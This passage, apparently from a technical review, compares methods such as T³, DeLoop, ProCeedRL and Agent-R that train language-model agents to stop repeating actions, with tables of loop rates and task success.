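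It also reduced computation. PPO needed 66.4 percent as many tokens as it otherwise would to reach a reward of 0.65 on circuits, and GSPO needed 76.3 percent as many to reach 0.96 on number guessing. The experiments measured scores and tokens, not how often the trained agents still repeated themselves.

Small or weak models gained less. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and Llama-3.1-8B improved only slightly. Zou and colleagues suggest that such models get trapped so early that little useful text remains after the cut.

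### Why cutting might help

Zou and colleagues argue that cutting a run short protects the credit of the useful steps before the cut. In the failed runs they compared, early tokens had higher average advantages with T³ than without it. But their PPO training set γ and λ to 1, so for a given value estimate, the first steps of a failed run get the same credit whether the run ends after 5 turns or 15.

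A simpler explanation is possible. If a run that T³ ends earns nothing, the agent loses the whole reward for a stall that would otherwise only have lengthened the run. Training would then discourage wasted steps even when the agent would have recovered from them.

An experiment with random cuts supports this. On circuits, the researchers ended runs at random instead of looking for a stall:

| PPO on circuit decoding | Score |
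|---|---|
| No cuts | 61.7 |
| T³, two turns without progress | 69.2 |
| T³, three turns | 77.8 |
| T³, four turns | 79.3 |
| Random cut, 10% chance per step | 69.0 |
| Random cut, 20% chance per step | 57.5 |
| Random cut, 50% chance per step | 13.2 |

If each step has a 10 percent chance of ending the run, and we again assume that a cut run earns nothing, a success after *n* steps keeps its reward with probability 0.9ⁿ. On average, this is the same as a discount factor of 0.9, which puts strong pressure on the agent to finish quickly. That pressure alone did as well as T³ with a window of two turns. It produced almost half of T³'s 16.2-point gain, and the rest came from detecting the stall properly.

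If each step has a 50 percent chance of success, only about 3 percent of runs get through five steps. After training, the agent scored about the same as it had before, 12.5.

Cutting runs too late is less harmful but less useful. On situation puzzles, waiting for nine "Unknown" replies instead of five removed nearly all of the gain. On film preferences, waiting for seven bad updates instead of two removed the entire gain.

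### Detecting a stall without the answer

The rules for numbers and circuits need only the feedback the agent has already received, since software can use it to work out which candidates remain. The situation-puzzle rule relies on a judge that knows the solution, and the film rules compare the agent's estimate with the true preferences. In real tasks, developers often have no such answer to check each step against.

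The researchers tried replacements for both. For situation puzzles, they ended a run when a question was very similar in meaning to an earlier one. With a similarity threshold of 0.9, the score was 39.4, nearly the same as with the judge. For film preferences, they ended the run when the agent's own estimate had almost stopped changing. The score was 44.3, 50.7 or 49.0, depending on the threshold, compared with 49.0 for the rule that used the truth and 42.0 for PPO alone.

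The results are encouraging, but an estimate also stops changing when the agent has found the right answer. A version that kept adjusting its threshold during training reached 60.3 at one setting but at most 44.3 at the other four, so the high score may have been luck.

### Turning a repeat into a preference pair

T³ throws away the part of a run where the agent is stuck. Chen and colleagues instead train on it, using a method they also call DeLoop. Their software runs the agent on training tasks and finds each exact repeat. It then looks later in the same run for the first action that isn't a repeat and differs from the repeated call. The two actions form a training pair, with the repeat as the rejected action and the later one as the preferred action. If the agent never breaks out of the loop, that repeat yields no pair.

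In the server example from CodeGym, the rejected action is one of the repeated searches, and the preferred action is the later call that marks the server as visited. The software can build this pair without a score, a correct answer or a judge.

The training method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Let *x* be the history just before the repeat, *y*⁺ the preferred action and *y*⁻ the rejected one. The model in training gives an action the probability π, and a frozen copy of the original model gives it π_ref. The loss is

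−log σ(β × [log(π(*y*⁺ | *x*)/π_ref(*y*⁺ | *x*)) − log(π(*y*⁻ | *x*)/π_ref(*y*⁻ | *x*))]),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) and β, set to 0.05, controls how strongly the loss responds to the gap between the two actions. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred action more probable *relative to* the rejected one. Neither action has to become more probable than before.

In one training run, the preferred and rejected actions both became less probable, and the model mainly learned what to avoid. The average log-probability of the preferred actions fell by 7.1, from −44.0 to −51.1, while that of the rejected actions fell by 92.0, from −40.6 to −132.6. The gap therefore grew by 84.9. Multiplying this by 0.05 gives 4.25, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.014, compared with 0.69 at the start.

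In the kitchen example, run B would produce six pairs, one for each wasted look, all with cupboard 3 as the preferred choice. Run C would produce no pairs because the agent never escapes its loop, so learning from an agent's own recoveries only works where the agent sometimes recovers.

### Fewer loops at every model size

Chen and colleagues trained each model on pairs from its own runs, using 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B, 2,331 for the 14-billion-parameter version and 2,244 for the 32-billion-parameter version. They then tested the models on CodeGym with summarised histories.

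| Model | Runs with a loop | Steps per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 15.0 → 4.7 | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 | 45.1% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 13.5 → 8.8 | 37.7% → 44.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 19.2 → 15.0 | 49.7% → 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.5 → 5.7 | 17.8% → 19.4% |

A shorter run has fewer chances to loop, but that doesn't explain the whole drop. Among Qwen3-8B runs of 11 to 20 steps, 69.1 percent contained a loop before training and 29.2 percent afterwards. The share of actions that were repeats also fell at every stage of a run.

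Other training methods left more loops in Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Runs with a loop | Steps per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 15.0 | 25.1% |
| Imitating solved runs | 42.7% | 10.6 | 21.3% |
| Preference pairs ranked by task outcome | 34.7% | 11.0 | 25.7% |
| Looping pairs built with task outcomes | 22.3% | 8.1 | 25.7% |
| GRPO, one loop-based reward per run | 47.3% | 13.5 | 25.3% |
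| GRPO, a penalty on each looping action | 15.0% | 6.4 | 24.7% |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 4.7 | 25.9% |

The two GRPO rows give unusually direct evidence that a single reward for the whole run is a poor way to correct wasted steps. Both versions trained on loops, but penalizing the looping actions themselves left less than a third as many looping runs as the single reward did. Each version was evaluated only once, on 300 tasks, though the 32-point gap is far too large to be noise.

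Chen and colleagues left GRPO trained on task success out of the table because they expected a single reward per run to provide too little signal. The table therefore doesn't show whether DeLoop outperforms that standard method.

### Is the next different action a better one?

DeLoop assumes that an action the agent took later would have been better at the time of the repeat. This is often reasonable, because between the repeat and the preferred action the run contains only more repeats or the same call with a new result. Unless one of those calls returned new information, the agent could have taken the preferred action immediately.

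The preferred actions matter. Replacing them with preferred actions from other pairs lowered the loop rate only to 36.1 percent, and replacing them with random actions from the agent's own history lowered it to 41.9 percent. Imitating the preferred actions without rejecting the repeats left it at 37.7 percent. The standard rule picks the first later non-repeating action from the same run. Picking a random one instead worked about as well, with a loop rate of 3.7 percent and success of 23.3 percent. A stricter rule, which required the agent to keep getting new observations afterwards, gave no improvement.

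But an action can break a loop without making progress. In the data for Qwen3-8B, 82.6 percent of the pairs come from runs that failed, and some of the preferred actions just submit an answer. Likewise, if an agent in the kitchen circled between two cupboards and then walked off empty-handed, walking off would become the preferred action.

The effect shows in what the trained agent does next. The researchers took 250 points where Qwen3-8B had looped and asked each version of the model for one action:

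| Next action | Before training | After DeLoop |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the looping call | 15.6% | 6.0% |
| Takes the recorded loop-breaking action | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Submits an answer | 3.6% | 24.0% |
| Does something else | 45.2% | 33.2% |
| Writes something the software can't read | 14.8% | 17.6% |

The trained agent looped less. It was much more likely to finish, but no more likely to make the move that had broken the loop. Finishing isn't always bad, since an agent that has no idea how to continue may as well stop. On 164 of the 300 test tasks, the trained agent answered within four steps on average. Both agents solved 30.1 percent of these tasks, but the trained agent took 2.7 steps on average and the untrained agent took 13.0.

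DeLoop may also teach an agent to guess when context compression has removed an earlier answer from its history. If the agent asks again and uses the answer in its next action, DeLoop counts the second request as a loop. It then trains the agent to take that action without asking, from a history that doesn't contain the answer.

In one experiment, the untrained agent repeated an earlier call in 53.3 percent of samples when its history had no record of that call, and the trained agent did so in 20.7 percent. Chen and colleagues present this as a strength, because the trained agent avoids loops even without the record. But the agent may also be skipping calls it needs. Where repeating a call was reasonable because its result could change, training reduced repeated calls from 51.7 to 36.1 percent.

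Training still removed far more waste than useful checking. Exact repeats fell from 24.9 to 2.5 percent of all steps, and repeated calls that returned something new fell from 10.6 to 5.8 percent. No experiment tested the assumption directly by replaying both actions from the moment of the repeat.

### Repairing a run instead of cutting it

Neither T³ nor DeLoop can teach the agent in run C to open cupboard 3, because the agent never opens it in that run. *ProCeedRL* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) changes what happens during the run. After each step, a critic model scores the action and its result from 0 to 10. If the score is 3 or lower, the software rewinds the environment, and a model writes a replacement action using the critic's comments. The agent then continues from there. In run C, a good critic would give a low score to the first return to cupboard 1, and the agent might open cupboard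 3 instead. If it did, training would have a successful run to learn from.

Only half the runs in each group get this help. The agent would hardly ever choose some of the replacement actions, and training hard on these can make the agent unstable. Gao and colleagues therefore multiply the training signal for each token of a replacement by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the agent gives that token. The weight is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at *p* = 0.01. This precaution is sensible, but it weakens the training signal where an agent deep in a loop might need it most.

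With Qwen3-8B, ProCeedRL solved 51.4 percent of ALFWorld tasks of the kind used in training, compared with 45.2 percent for DAPO, the GRPO variant it builds on. A model trained only to imitate the successful repaired runs solved 57.1 percent. On five question-answering benchmarks that require web searches, ProCeedRL beat DAPO by 2.8 to 5.9 points. The smallest model gained little, and in unfamiliar ALFWorld settings it did slightly worse than with DAPO.

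Generating each repaired run took 1.8 to 2.5 times the resources of an ordinary one. The critic can also be wrong, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a replacement may be no better than the original. When they rewound about twice as many steps in the search tasks, accuracy on MuSiQue, one of the harder benchmarks, fell from 29.5 to 19.1 percent, which was below the accuracy with DAPO. The method also needs an environment that software can rewind. Otherwise, the critic has to judge each action before seeing its result.

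*Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses finished runs to build examples of an agent recovering from a mistake. The runs come from *Monte Carlo tree search*, which tries many continuations from the same points and explores the promising ones more. This produces good and bad runs that share a beginning. The agent's own model then reviews the bad run and picks the first action it recognises as a mistake. The software cuts the run there, inserts a short reflection on the error, and attaches the rest of the good run. One illustration in the paper shows an agent that is supposed to boil water but keeps opening the same kitchen door.

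Training teaches the agent to produce the reflection and the good continuation. The mistake stays in the agent's history, but the agent is not trained to imitate it. The researchers repeat the process as the agent improves, so that it can learn to recognise earlier mistakes.

For run C, this method could attach run A's look into cupboard 3 right after the first pointless look, which works because looking changes nothing. But the good continuation comes from a run where the mistake never happened. If the agent had already moved the mug to the wrong room, the attached text would show it taking the mug out of cupboard 3 when the mug was no longer there.

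Yuan and colleagues report a 5.59 percent improvement across three environments over the methods they compared. Chen and colleagues adapted the splicing idea to CodeGym. With 1,000 training pairs each, the adapted version lowered Qwen3-8B's loop rate to 52.3 percent and DeLoop lowered it to 45.1 percent. The adaptation used ordinary runs, so it doesn't test the full method with its tree search.

### Do fewer loops bring more success?

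DeLoop's results suggest that loops were not the main reason agents failed, because the models that lost the most loops tended to gain the least. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B almost stopped looping but gained only 0.8 and 1.6 points. The 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models kept more of their loops and gained about 7 points. Qwen3.5-9B still looped in a quarter of its runs and gained 5.6 points.

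The two models with the smallest gains were the ones that cut their runs to about five steps. They avoided wasted steps but used few of the steps they saved for other work. The larger Qwen3 models still took more than eight steps per task, so they may have used more of their step budget productively. When Qwen3-8B was trained more heavily, with a higher learning rate, it looped in only 0.7 percent of runs, but it took 1.6 steps per task and its success rate fell to 19.3 percent.

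Model size can't be the whole explanation. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on the 8,000 pairs from the smaller model, its loop rate fell to 9.3 percent, but its success rate also fell slightly, to 44.3 percent. When trained on its own pairs, the model looped slightly more, but its success rate was 52.3 percent. The two sets differed in size as well as source, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered, but it does show that reducing loops isn't enough to raise success.

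Success can also rise while the loop rate barely changes. Training Qwen3-8B only on pairs from environments other than CodeGym raised its CodeGym success from 25.1 to 31.3 percent, but its loop rate stayed almost unchanged at 55.3 percent. Adding 4,635 pairs from ALFWorld and other environments to the original 8,000 produced DeLoop-Mix, which solved 30.3 percent with a loop rate of 10.1 percent. Most of the extra success therefore probably came from something other than fewer loops.

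Part of the larger models' gain came from recovering about 7 of the roughly 9 percentage points of success they had lost to context compression. But Qwen3-32B also improved with its full history, from 46.3 to 51.3 percent, so training did more than help it work from summaries. Its success on ALFWorld also rose, from 33.6 to 42.5 percent, after training on CodeGym alone.

Transfer was weaker for Qwen3-8B. These are the results for DeLoop-Mix in four other environments:

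| Environment | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 55.2% → 27.6% | 37.3% → 38.1% |
| Open-AgentRL | 79.0% → 73.5% | 43.9% → 45.5% |
| AppWorld | 73.7% → 40.9% | 7.0% → 5.8% |
| ScienceWorld | 96.5% → 83.5% | 3.5% → 1.5% |

In web research on BrowseComp-Plus, the loop rate fell from 22.4 to 1.2 percent with no change in accuracy. The two environments where success fell contributed no training pairs. The drops are small, but the agent had almost no successes to lose. An agent that solves 7 percent of its tasks probably lacks the skill to solve most of the others, and the steps it saves by avoiding loops don't give it that skill.
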